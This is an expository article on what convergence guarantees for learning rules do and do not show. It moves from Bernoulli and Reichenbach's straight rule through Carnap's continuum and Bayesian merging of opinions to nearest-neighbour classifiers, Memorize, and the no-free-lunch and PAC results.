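# Convergence guarantees for learning algorithms: what they establish and whether they tell good learning rules from bad

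## What a convergence guarantee says, and what it means for one to discriminate

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns data into an output, such as an estimate of a quantity, a classifier that sorts photographs, or a policy for choosing actions. A convergence guarantee is a proof that the output approaches a target as the data, the training time or the computing power grows without limit. The target might be the true value of the quantity, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach, or the best possible policy. Mathematicians have proved such results since Jacob Bernoulli's law of large numbers, published in 1713, and a new method in statistics or machine learning often comes with one. Since 2025, some arguments for the safety of AI systems have also relied on them.

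Philosophers have put even more weight on convergence. In the late 19th century, Charles Sanders Peirce justified induction by arguing that anyone who persists in it must eventually correct the errors it leads to. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, traces this idea to present-day statistics and machine learning. He also notes Rudolf Carnap's 1945 objection that people care about the short run, where norms for the long run are no help. The same worry applies to learning algorithms, because we may learn little about whether an algorithm is good from a proof that it converges.

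### Learning rules and two senses of convergence

A learning rule is a function from the data so far to an output. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, spells this out for classification: the rule receives a finite ordered list of labelled examples and returns a classifier, which assigns a label to every possible instance, including those nobody has seen yet. Running time plays no part in the definition. Write $A_n$ for the output of rule $A$ after $n$ observations. A convergence guarantee concerns the infinite sequence $A_1, A_2, A_3, \dots$

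Because the data are random, nobody can prove that the sequence will always reach its target. A fair coin could land heads for ever. Bottou notes in *Online Learning and Stochastic Approximations* that a consistent run of very improbable examples can mislead any algorithm that learns from one example at a time. Proofs therefore aim for a weaker guarantee than convergence in every case.

Convergence in probability means that, for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, the chance that $A_n$ misses the target by more than $\varepsilon$ tends to zero. Bernoulli's theorem is that the share of heads in $n$ tosses converges in this sense to the coin's true chance of heads. *Theory of Probability. An Elementary Treatise against a Historical Background* (2018) points out that the quantity tending to zero in this theorem is a probability, not the difference between the share and the true chance.

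Almost sure convergence is stronger. It requires the sequence itself to converge to the target with probability 1, as the share of heads does. A rule converges only in probability if, at each step $n$, it outputs garbage with probability $1/n$ and the right answer otherwise, independently of the other steps. The chance of garbage tends to zero, but the sum $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots$ is infinite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the rule outputs garbage infinitely often with probability 1. If the chance of garbage is $1/n^2$ instead, the sum is finite, and with probability 1 the garbage stops after some step. An observer can't tell which step that was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) borrows a phrase from William James for this: "no bell tolls" when inquiry has reached the right answer.

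### What it is that converges

An algorithm's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), its error and its behaviour on particular inputs can each converge without the others. Bottou proves different kinds of convergence for different cost functions. If the cost function has a single minimum and its slope always leads down towards it, he proves that the parameters converge almost surely to that minimum. If there are several minima, he proves only that the cost approaches some value and its slope tends to zero. The slope is zero at the best minimum, but also at poor minima, at saddle points and on plateaus, and Bottou remarks that everyone who trains multi-layer networks knows these possibilities well.

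The perceptron, a classifier from 1957, shows that a learning rule's parameters can converge without its labels becoming correct. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. Its loss is zero when it labels every example correctly, and also when all its weights are zero. Bottou reports that if no straight boundary separates the two classes, the weights quickly tend towards zero, so the parameters converge and the loss falls to its minimum. But the sign of the total depends only on the direction of the weight vector, which can keep changing as the vector shrinks, so the labels may never settle, let alone become correct.

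### The same claim with and without a number

Let $L(A_m)$ be the probability that the classifier learned from $m$ examples mislabels a fresh one, and let $L^*$ be the lowest such probability within the class of classifiers under consideration. An asymptotic guarantee reads as follows. For every tolerance $\varepsilon$, every failure probability $\delta$ and every distribution $D$ of the data, there exists a number $m_0$ such that for all $m \ge m_0$

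$$P\big[L(A_m) \le L^* + \varepsilon\big] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

A sufficient sample size exists, and that is all. It may depend on $D$, which is exactly what the learner does not know.

Now the finite-sample version. For the rule that picks whichever classifier makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples, Sterkenburg gives a bound that holds for every $m$ and every $D$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

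$$L(A_m) \le L^* + 2c\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}} .$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of instances that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. With $d = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.1 at 1,300 examples and 0.01 at 130,000. The formula does not depend on the distribution, but deriving it requires assuming that $d$ is finite and that all examples come independently from one fixed distribution. Learning theorists also study intermediate guarantees, which differ in what the sufficient sample size may depend on.

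The change swaps the order of "there exists" and "for every". Lin illustrates this with a problem without probabilities, in which an inquirer observes ravens one by one and must say whether all ravens are black. Ideally, the same number of ravens would be enough to guarantee a correct answer in every possible world. No method achieves that, because the next raven could always be the first white one. If the number may vary from world to world, the ordinary method of answering "all black" until a non-black raven turns up succeeds.

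A finite-sample formula can still be unusable. The constant $c$ is a minor problem, because a reader can often work out its value from the proof. Quantities that depend on the unknown distribution are a bigger problem. For example, Sterkenburg discusses a rule that searches through an infinite series of ever richer classes. Its error term depends on which class contains the best classifier. Statisticians call this an oracle bound, because only an oracle would know which class that is.

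The proof of a limit theorem may contain a numerical bound even when the theorem states none. *Proof mining* is a branch of logic that looks for numerical content in proofs of pure existence claims. *A systematic way of analysing proofs in probability theory* (2026) presents general theorems for extracting an explicit bounding function from proofs of almost sure statements.

### Rates and regret

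A rate of convergence describes how fast the remaining error shrinks. The most common rate is $1/\sqrt{n}$, at which halving the error takes four times as much data. Newey and McFadden, in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, a standard reference in econometrics, work mostly with estimators $\hat\theta$ for which $\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta - \theta_0)$ approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and some variance $V$, where $\theta_0$ is the true value. A smaller $V$ means shorter confidence intervals in large samples, so $V$ gives a reason to choose one convergent estimator over another, which convergence alone does not.

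But a rate of this kind still describes behavior in the limit. *The Brouwer Lecture 2005* gives an example with 1,000 observations and a true frequency of at most 0.002, where a Poisson distribution describes the estimate much better than the normal distribution from asymptotic theory does. When the true frequency is exactly 0.002, that normal distribution assigns about 8% probability to negative frequencies.

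Regret suits problems in which a rule acts again and again and pays for each mistake. It is the total loss over $T$ rounds minus the total loss of a reference, usually the best single choice in hindsight:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) - \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a),$$

where $\ell_t(a)$ is the loss from action $a$ in round $t$ and $a_t$ is the action the rule took. If $R_T/T$ tends to zero, the rule does as well as the reference on average in the long run. That is an asymptotic guarantee. A bound such as $R_T \le 2\sqrt{T}$ for every $T$ is a finite-time one, and it counts mistakes from the first round on.

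### The delay argument

Given any convergent rule $A$ and any whole number $N$, we can define a rule $B$ that outputs 42 for the first $N$ observations, whatever the data, and copies $A$ from then on, and $B$ also converges.

To prove this, suppose $A$ converges in probability, and fix $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For all $n$ beyond some $n_0$, the output $A_n$ misses the target by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability below $\delta$. The outputs of $A$ and $B$ are identical beyond the larger of $n_0$ and $N$, so the same bound holds for $B$ there. If $A$ converges almost surely, then $B_n$ converges to the target on every data sequence where $A_n$ does, because the two differ in at most $N$ places.

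Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT or Sample Size*, gives this example with $N$ near $10^{10}$ and the maximum likelihood estimator as $A$. An analyst who collected one observation a second would read 42 for about 317 years. Geyer draws the lesson from Lucien Le Cam, who wrote in 1986 that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". Probability theorists treat this as part of what a limit theorem is. *On permutation-invariance of limit theorems* (2017) says the "crucial feature" of such theorems is that their validity does not depend on finitely many terms.

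Despite the delay, $B$ has the same convergence rate and asymptotic variance as $A$. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the delay adds at most $N$ to the regret, and $N/T$ still tends to zero as $T$ grows. If some sample size suffices for $A$ under every distribution, one also exists for $B$, since the larger of that size and $N+1$ will do. $B$ fails only guarantees that give an explicit number. For example, if 1,300 examples provably suffice for $A$ and $N$ is $10^{10}$, $B$ does not meet that guarantee. If each round of nonsense costs 0.5 more than the best fixed choice, $B$ breaks the regret bound $2\sqrt{T}$ as soon as $N$ exceeds 16.

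The proof tacitly assumes, in the words "copies $A$ from then on", that early errors do no lasting harm. This holds for coins, because a coin lands the same way whatever the last estimate was. It may not hold for gradient descent, which starts each step from the parameters left by the previous one. If the nonsense overwrites those parameters, the algorithm restarts from a bad place and, when there are several minima, may end in a worse one. The assumption fails for a robot that falls down the stairs in its first $N$ steps and is damaged beyond repair. Where such traps exist (states from which no later action can recover the lost value), a guarantee of reaching the best value does restrict early behaviour, and is much harder to get. A hospital that sets doses by the early estimate of 42 also harms its patients, even if the estimate later converges perfectly.

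### Asking for more than convergence

Philosophers of science have a reply to the delay argument, at least in simple problems. Lin also requires a method to be stable, meaning that once it gives the true answer, it keeps giving that answer as evidence accumulates. He proves that some methods for the raven problem are both convergent and stable, and that no such method ever answers "not all black" when every raven observed so far is black.

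To see why, suppose a method answers "not all ravens are black" after seeing ten black ravens. To converge in a world where all ravens are black, it must at some point switch to "all ravens are black". If a white raven turns up just after the switch, the method will have dropped a true answer. So requiring a method to converge, and never to drop a true answer, restricts what it can say after only ten ravens.

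The reply has limits, because a method that suspends judgement for the first $10^{10}$ ravens and then proceeds normally is also convergent and stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related requirement, to change one's mind as few times as possible, which also permits "no opinion yet" after any run of black ravens. So these conditions rule out perverse early answers but allow a method to suspend judgement at the start for any length of time. Lin notes that no method meets either standard exactly in statistical problems, so philosophers have to work with weaker ones.

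### Discriminating power

Call the discriminating power of a guarantee the extent to which having it separates rules that perform well at realistic sample sizes from rules that do not. The delay argument shows that among all conceivable rules a pure limit claim has next to none. That is a little unfair, since nobody proposes to output 42 for three centuries. Among the rules that people actually propose, a limit theorem may still be a useful sign. Geyer, for all his scorn, grants that asymptotic theory often works, and recommends it as a heuristic that the analyst then checks by simulation. In a genetics example of his the theory needed a correction with 500 individuals and none with 2,000. How much a particular guarantee discriminates is therefore something to find out case by case, with three questions:

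1. Which plainly bad rules also have the guarantee?
2. Which good rules lack it?
3. What does a finite-sample or finite-time analysis add, and what does it assume?

The standard defence of limit results is that they were only meant as a minimal test. Newey and McFadden call consistency, the convergence of an estimator to the true value, "a mild property", and say that econometricians usually consider an estimator inadequate without it. Sterkenburg allows that consistency could serve as a "sanity check", necessary but far from sufficient for a justified method.

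Anyone who argues this way concedes the first question and relies entirely on the second, where the defence is weaker than it looks. A pollster who rounds results to the nearest whole percentage point is using an inconsistent estimator: if the true share is 37.47%, the reported figure settles at 37% as the sample grows. With 1,000 respondents the sampling error is about 1.5 points, so the rounding hardly matters. The pollster can make the estimator consistent, without changing any actual poll, by announcing that the rounding will stop after $10^{10}$ respondents. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in a textbook passage that Sterkenburg quotes, likewise observe that it is easy to make any algorithm consistent, and they doubt that it is wise to choose between algorithms on that ground.

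Still, the test does catch some bad rules in their undoctored form. Newey and McFadden mention the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that the sample average is not a consistent estimate of its centre. The average of $n$ Cauchy observations has exactly the same distribution as a single one, so an analyst who averages a million of them does no better than one who keeps the first and discards the rest. Here inconsistency is a symptom of a real problem, but the average is useless because its distribution doesn't improve at any finite sample size.

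## Estimating a frequency: one limit, infinitely many rules

Estimating how often a coin lands heads is one of the simplest learning problems, yet philosophers have debated for decades what convergence proves about it. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, began the debate in 1933 with a new answer to David Hume, who had argued in the 18th century that nobody can prove the future will resemble the past. Reichenbach agreed with Hume, but compared the scientist to a physician who can't promise that an operation will save a patient and knows that nothing else will.

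### The straight rule and its rivals

A sequence of tosses has a limiting frequency $p$ if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a toss after which the share of heads always stays within $\varepsilon$ of $p$. The straight rule estimates $p$ as the share of heads so far. If a limit exists, the straight rule converges to it by definition. If no limit exists, no rule can find one. Reichenbach therefore argued that we lose nothing by using the straight rule.

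Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, objects that a soothsayer could still foresee each event in a world without limiting frequencies. Reichenbach had replied that the soothsayer's successes would form a sequence with a limit, and that the straight rule would converge to it. Briesen points out that this supports using the straight rule to assess soothsayers but doesn't explain why anyone should use it on coins.

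A different problem matters more here. Reichenbach himself noticed that the straight rule has infinitely many rivals. Let $h$ be the number of heads in $n$ tosses. Every rule of the form

$$\frac{h}{n} + c_n, \qquad c_n \to 0,$$

converges to the same limit. The requirement does exclude some bad rules, such as always adding 0.1 to the observed share. But it puts no bound on $c_n$ at any particular $n$.

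Some of the rivals are famous. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the data. Rudolf Carnap later put it in a family, his "continuum of inductive methods", with a weight $\lambda$ that works like a number of imaginary tosses, half of them heads:

$$\frac{h + \lambda/2}{n + \lambda}.$$

Carnap's rule is the straight rule when $\lambda = 0$ and Laplace's rule when $\lambda = 2$. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the straight rule gives 0.70, Laplace's rule gives 0.667, and Carnap's rule with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ gives 0.502. If the true value is 0.7, the average estimate with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ is too low by $200/(n + 1{,}000)$ after $n$ tosses. This bias takes 19,000 tosses to fall to 0.01.

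The estimate converges to the true frequency $p$ for every finite weight, even a trillion. Only an infinite weight fails, because the estimate then stays at 0.5 whatever the data. Convergence rates don't distinguish between finite weights either. The bias from the weight shrinks like $1/n$ while the random error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so all finite weights give the same rate and the same asymptotic variance, $p(1-p)$.

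Reichenbach preferred the straight rule, $c_n = 0$, because an arbitrary correction might delay convergence, so he considered zero the least risky choice. He also thought the choice mattered little, since all these rules eventually converge to the same value. Briesen adds that the straight rule is simpler, and that the other rules work only because they gradually approach it. These reasons for choosing the straight rule don't follow from its convergence.

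### Salmon's extra conditions

Wesley Salmon, who had studied under Reichenbach, worked on these problems for decades. *The short run* (1955) discusses Peirce's question of why anyone who must decide now should care about long-run probabilities, but it does not try to choose between convergent rules. *On Vindicating Induction* (1963) tries to choose between them by adding two requirements. "Normalizing conditions" require the estimates to behave like frequencies, so that the estimates for all the possible outcomes add up to 1. "Linguistic invariance" requires that an estimate not depend on the language used to describe the data.

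These conditions are surprisingly strong. Suppose the estimate $f(m)$ for an outcome depends only on how often it has occurred, $m$, and on the number of observations $n$. Divide the observations into three kinds, with counts $a$, $b$ and $n-a-b$. The three estimates must add up to 1. If we now give the first two kinds a common name, two estimates must add up to 1, and subtracting one equation from the other leaves

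$$f(a) + f(b) = f(a+b).$$

Setting $a = b = 0$ gives $f(0) = 0$, so $f(n) = 1$. Since $n$ copies of $f(1)$ add up to $f(n)$, we get $f(1) = 1/n$, and therefore $f(m) = m/n$. This leaves only the straight rule at every sample size.

Laplace's rule fails because it adds one imaginary observation for each kind of outcome. If an observer counts tails with the date upright and tails with the date upside down as separate outcomes, the estimate for heads drops from 8/12 (0.667) to 8/13 (0.615), although the coin and the tosses are the same.

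This argument constrains the estimate after ten tosses, but the resulting rule puts the long-run share of heads at 100% after a single toss that lands heads. The straight rule can also give conflicting estimates when the same evidence is described in different terms. Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things examined before some date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Before that date, every green emerald in the sample is also grue, so the straight rule projects both descriptions, which conflict about emeralds not examined before it. Salmon had to restrict the predicates to which the rule applies. According to *Means-Ends Epistemology* (Schulte 2001), he concluded that Reichenbach's argument had to be supplemented with separate norms of inductive rationality, such as Bayesian ones. In *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, Salmon also acknowledged that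 Reichenbach had not persuaded most other philosophers.

### What a finite number of tosses can guarantee

For the straight rule there is a guarantee with a number in it. If the tosses are independent and each has the same chance $p$ of heads, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$P\left(\left|\frac{h}{n} - p\right| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $n = \ln(40)/0.005$, or 738 tosses after rounding up. This number suffices for every $p$ but is conservative, since the normal approximation suggests that about 385 tosses are enough for a fair coin.

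Carnap's rule with weight 1,000 does not have this guarantee. If $p = 0.7$, its average estimate after 738 tosses is still 0.585. For a two-headed coin, the rule takes 9,000 tosses to come within 0.05 of the true value, 1.

But Hoeffding's inequality requires much stronger assumptions than Reichenbach's. He assumed only that a limit exists, and under that assumption no number of tosses guarantees that the observed frequency is close to the limit. A sequence can begin with 738 heads, and heads can still have a limiting frequency of zero. The figure of 738 depends on the tosses being independent and the chance of heads being constant, and a constant chance is the kind of uniformity that Hume said nobody could prove.

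Even with those assumptions, a finite-sample comparison need not produce a single winner. The mean squared error of a rule in Carnap's family is its variance plus its squared bias:

$$\frac{np(1-p) + \lambda^2\left(p - \tfrac12\right)^2}{(n+\lambda)^2}.$$

For 10 tosses this comes to:

| Rule | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.7$ | $p = 0.95$ | Worst case over all $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight rule | 0.0250 | 0.0210 | 0.0048 | 0.0250 |
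| Laplace's rule | 0.0174 | 0.0157 | 0.0089 | 0.0174 |
| Carnap's rule, weight 1,000 | below 0.0001 | 0.0392 | 0.1985 | 0.2451 |

After ten tosses, which of the three rules is best depends on $p$, the quantity being estimated. Laplace's rule does better than the straight rule when $p$ is between about 0.14 and 0.86, and worse outside that range. Carnap's rule, which almost ignores the data, does better than the straight rule when $p$ is between about 0.35 and 0.65. Carnap's rule is therefore the best of the three for an ordinary coin, but it could do very badly for a drawing pin.

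One way to rank the rules is by their worst-case squared error. Laplace's rule then beats the straight rule at every sample size, which undermines Reichenbach's claim about the smallest risk, at least if risk is measured this way. For 10 tosses, the lowest possible worst-case error is 0.0144, achieved with a weight of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2. But this ranking depends on choosing squared error and on guarding against the worst coin. A statistician who expects extreme values of $p$ may reasonably prefer the straight rule.

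### When two Bayesians come to agree

A Bayesian sets the weight explicitly by choosing a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of $p$, and then updates it on the data. Laplace's estimate is the average value of $p$ after updating a flat prior. A weight of 1,000 corresponds to a prior sharply peaked at 0.5. The standard defence of this freedom to choose is that enough evidence outweighs the prior, so people with very different priors end up agreeing.

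David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem of this kind in 1962. Two people with priors $P$ and $Q$ watch the same data. If any event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$ (a condition called absolute continuity), then with probability 1 according to $Q$, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event in the whole future tends to zero. When the condition holds in both directions, the two "agree on what events are possible", as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* notes that both people then regard this merging as certain.

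The condition rules out a pair in which one person is certain that the coin is fair and the other has a flat prior. It allows the priors behind Laplace's rule and Carnap's rule with weight 1,000, so those two opinions must merge, but they do so very slowly. Suppose the coin has landed heads in exactly 70% of 19,000 tosses. The two estimates are then 0.70 and 0.69, a difference of only 0.01. But the prior behind Laplace's rule now leads to a probability of about 93% that the long-run share of heads exceeds 0.695, and the prior behind Carnap's rule leads to about 6%.

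Two people whose opinions merge could both be wrong. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) examines when Bayesians converge to the truth. For a coin, a prior that gives some probability to every interval of possible chances converges to the true chance with probability 1, whatever that chance is. David Freedman showed in the 1960s that when a random process has infinitely many possible outcomes, typical priors rule out no region of hypotheses but still fail to converge for typical truths. Some even lead to near certainty in a particular false hypothesis. In that setting, a proof of convergence does distinguish one open-minded prior from another.

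Belot stresses that Bayesians do not themselves notice the difference between priors that converge on many hypotheses and priors that converge on few. By Freedman's theorem, every prior assigns probability zero to the set of hypotheses on which it fails to converge. This is true even of the prior of someone who is certain that a coin lands heads one time in three, and who will learn the truth only if the coin does land heads one time in three. The guarantee "by my own lights I will almost surely converge" therefore cannot distinguish good priors from bad ones, because it holds for every prior.

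Belot's main objection concerns a Bayesian who sees a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time. After each digit, the Bayesian states the probability that the whole sequence is the binary expansion of a rational number, and so eventually repeats. A prior is open-minded if, whatever the digits so far, some further digits would bring this probability to at least one half and others would bring it below. An adversary can then show digits from a repeating sequence until the probability is high, switch to a non-repeating one until it is low, and keep alternating forever. Belot proves that the sequences on which an open-minded prior fails are typical in a topological sense, even though the prior gives them a total probability of zero. He concludes that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance.

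Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replies that a topologically large set need not have positive probability, since topology concerns closeness and probability concerns rational belief. He also shows that no prior can be open-minded in Belot's sense about every set of sequences, so it is unclear why a Bayesian should want to be open-minded about this one. He mainly proposes interpreting convergence in terms of an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations, because nobody observes an infinite sequence. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, avoids the conclusion by dropping the axiom of countable additivity, which says that the probability that one of a countable infinity of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) answers that Elga's proposal supports opinions that can converge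 to certainty in a falsehood.

Huttegger's reply seems the most natural one, but accepting it means giving up some of the reassurance that the limit provided. The theorem doesn't establish how soon two people will agree or find the truth, which is what matters with finite data.

### Counting changes of mind

Schulte takes a different route from Salmon's. He keeps Reichenbach's idea of judging methods by the goals they achieve, and adds other goals besides convergence. In one of his examples, physicists want to know whether a particle exists, and assume that some experiment will eventually detect it if it does. As in the raven problem, a physicist who believes in the particle before any detection must eventually give up that belief if no detection comes, or risk being wrong for ever, and a later detection may then force a second change of mind. A physicist who starts by answering "no such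 particle", and switches only if an experiment detects it, changes their mind at most once.

Minimizing the worst-case number of changes therefore rules out the believer's method, but it still allows a method that gives no answer for the first $10^{10}$ experiments. Schulte excludes this method by also requiring that no other reliable method converge at least as early on every possible data sequence and earlier on some. If the particle doesn't exist, answering "no" at once converges $10^{10}$ experiments earlier, and if it does exist, answering "no" at once never converges later. Schulte proves that the only method that meets all the requirements is to answer "no" until a detection. He and Kevin Kelly prove that in a version of Goodman's riddle where emeralds may switch from green to blue at any date, the only such method is to project "all emeralds are green" until a blue one turns up.

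The argument so far depends on the assumption that every particle will eventually show up. *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (Lin, 2022) drops the corresponding assumption in the raven problem, so a white raven may stay hidden for ever. Two worlds can then produce the same data but have different true answers, and no method converges in both. Lin compares nine standards of convergence and identifies the highest achievable one. It requires a method to converge in almost all worlds (in a topological sense), to do so on a set of worlds that no other method can enlarge, and never to drop a true answer. Only methods that infer "all ravens are black" from black ravens meet this standard. Methods that suspend judgement for ever or infer the opposite fail. A method that waits for $10^{10}$ ravens before making the inference can still meet the standard, because it converges in the same worlds as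 one that starts earlier.

None of this applies directly to the coin. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the next toss moves the straight rule's estimate from 0.7 to either 0.727 or 0.636, and once both sides have come up, every further toss changes it. Laplace's and Carnap's estimates never stop changing either, so counting revisions cannot rank the three rules. Cory Juhl has studied what follows from requiring convergent frequency rules to be fast. But speed depends on the sequence as well as the rule. Carnap's rule starts close to the answer if the limit is 0.5, but needs thousands more tosses than the other two rules to get close if the limit is 0.95.

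## Classifiers that are right in the limit, including one that only memorizes

A classifier has to label every possible instance, including those missing from its training data, whereas a frequency estimator only has to get one number right. Requiring a classifier's error to converge to the best possible value excludes some bad rules, but on many domains a rule that learns nothing about unseen cases still meets the requirement.

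Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1, and all examples again come independently from one fixed but unknown distribution $D$. A classifier's error is its probability of mislabelling a new case. Some error may be unavoidable. If a random 10% of the emails in a spam collection carry the wrong label, even someone who knows $D$ will disagree with 10% of the labels. The Bayes error, $R^*$, is the lowest error that any classifier could reach. A learning rule is universally consistent if its error converges to $R^*$ for every distribution $D$.

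### Nearest neighbours

The one-nearest-neighbour rule stores the training examples and gives a new instance the label of the closest stored one. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart worked out its limiting error in 1967. As data accumulate, the closest stored instance gets ever closer to the new one, so both have nearly the same chance of label 1. Let $r$ be the probability of the less likely label at that spot. The best possible guess is wrong with probability $r$. The rule is wrong whenever the two labels differ, which has probability $2r(1-r)$. Averaging over all spots gives

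$$R^* \le R_{\text{1-NN}} \le 2R^*(1-R^*).$$

With 10% noise everywhere, the error tends to 18%. The rule's error in the limit is at most twice the Bayes error, but the rule is not consistent in general.

Charles Stone proved in 1977 that a majority vote among the $k$ nearest neighbours is universally consistent, for instances described by finitely many numbers, if $k$ grows without limit while $k/n$ shrinks to zero. A growing $k$ averages out the noise, and a shrinking $k/n$ keeps the neighbours close to the instance being classified. Setting $k = \sqrt{n}$ meets both conditions. According to *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020), Stone's proof was the first to show that a universally consistent rule exists.

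But Stone's conditions constrain $k$ only in the limit. If $k$ is $\ln \ln n$, rounded down, the rule is universally consistent, yet it uses only three neighbours at both ten billion and $10^{23}$ examples. With 10% noise and all neighbours close by, three neighbours give an error of 12.2%. A rule that always uses 101 neighbours would have an error of almost exactly 10% under the same conditions, but it is not universally consistent. With 49% noise, for example, its error settles at about 49.8% rather than the optimal 49%.

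### Memorize

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) defines a rule called Memorize, which stores the training examples. For an instance it has seen, it outputs the majority label among the stored copies, and for anything else it outputs a default label, such as 0. Memorize is universally consistent on a countable domain, meaning one whose instances can be listed one by one, such as all possible emails.

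The proof uses the fact that the instances' probabilities add up to 1, so for some finite $N$, the $N$ most probable instances cover everything except a share $\varepsilon$. Each of these has probability above some $\eta > 0$, so the chance that at least one is missing from $m$ examples is at most $Ne^{-\eta m}$, which tends to zero as $m$ grows. If labels are noisy, each of these instances eventually appears often enough for its majority label to be the right one. The proof holds even if the rule infers nothing about one instance from another.

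Now take a million equally likely items, all with label 1. After $m$ examples, the expected share of items that Memorize has not seen, and therefore gets wrong, is

$$\left(1 - 10^{-6}\right)^m \approx e^{-m/1{,}000{,}000}.$$

After 100,000 examples, all labelled 1, the error is still about 90%. Reducing it to 1% takes about 4.6 million examples. A rule that outputs the most common label so far would make no errors after a single example, but it isn't consistent, because it predicts the same label for every item even when their labels differ.

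Memorize does much better when a few items make up most of the data. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives the same exponential curve for equally likely items, and a power-law curve when the probabilities follow a power law. If the probability of the $k$-th item is proportional to $1/k^2$, for example, the share of unseen items is about $0.69/\sqrt{m}$, so Memorize has an error of about 0.7% after 10,000 examples. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) studies a similar toy model and finds that even exponentially decreasing probabilities give an error that shrinks only like $1/m$. So how fast Memorize learns depends on the distribution and can't be inferred from its consistency.

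Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that the example "raises doubt about the usefulness of consistency guarantees". They hesitate even to call Memorize a learner, since it doesn't generalize. On a countable domain, Memorize also makes it easy to turn other rules into consistent ones. If a rule comes with a bound on its own true error, a combined rule can run it, keep the classifier when the bound is small enough, and otherwise switch to Memorize. The combination is consistent, although it sometimes replaces a decent classifier with a terrible one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David add that when a consistent rule performs badly, a user can't determine from the guarantee whether to collect more data or change the method.

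Sterkenburg considers the "sanity check" defence without settling the matter. The defence looks better on a continuous domain, and he cites a discussion by Ulrike von Luxburg and Bernhard Schölkopf of Memorize on the numbers between 0 and 1. If the instances have a continuous distribution, no exact number comes up twice. If all labels are also 1, Memorize has an error of 100% however many examples it has stored, so it fails the check. But computers store numbers with finite precision. There are about $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, and on this finite domain Memorize passes. Whether consistency excludes Memorize therefore depends on whether the mathematician treats pixel values as continuous or finite, and that choice doesn't affect how badly Memorize would do on real images.

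### No rule is fast everywhere

Stone's theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Luc Devroye showed in 1982 that no rate can hold for all distributions. Chapter 7 of the 1996 monograph *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, by Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi, covers this result in detail. In the version that Bousquet and colleagues give, for any learning rule and any function $R(n)$ that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution without label noise on which the rule's expected error is at least $R(n)$ at infinitely many sample sizes $n$.

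The idea behind the proof is to label each item in a countable list by a coin toss. Any rule will then, on average, be wrong on half of the unseen items, weighted by probability. We can choose the items' probabilities so that the unseen share shrinks as slowly as we like. If the probability of the $k$-th item is proportional to $1/(k \ln^2 k)$, starting from $k = 2$, the unseen share after $n$ examples shrinks roughly like $1/\ln n$, so halving the error reached with a million examples takes a trillion. With some more work, we can turn the average over coin tosses into one fixed labelling that is bad for the given rule.

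The theorem applies to every rule, including nearest neighbours, Memorize and rules not yet invented. No rule has a guaranteed rate that holds over all distributions, so comparing rules by such rates is pointless.

A related result, the no-free-lunch theorem, fixes the number of examples $m$ first. Its proof uses $2m$ equally likely items and again labels each by a coin toss. After $m$ examples, at least half of the items are unseen, and any rule gets half of those wrong on average. So for every rule there is some labelling on which its expected error is at least 25%.

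The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't contradict the consistency of Memorize, because, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David explain, the sample size and the distribution are chosen in a different order. In the theorem, an adversary sees the sample size and then picks a bad distribution, while in the definition of consistency the distribution is fixed first and the sample can then be made as large as necessary. If the sample has 100,000 examples, the adversary picks a distribution over 200,000 items. Memorize's expected error on that distribution falls to 1% with about 921,000 examples if there is no noise, but for a sample of that size the adversary would have picked a distribution over 1.84 million items.

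### What the sufficient sample size may depend on

Learning theorists distinguish three grades of guarantee. Each requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the rule's error exceed a competing classifier's by at most $\varepsilon$. The grades differ in what one has to know to state a sufficient sample size.

| Guarantee | The sufficient sample size may depend on | Achievable for |
|---|---|---|
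| PAC learnability | $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ | classes with finite VC dimension |
| Nonuniform learnability | $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the competing classifier | countable unions of such classes |
| Universal consistency | $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the competing classifier and the distribution | all classifiers on a countable domain, for example |

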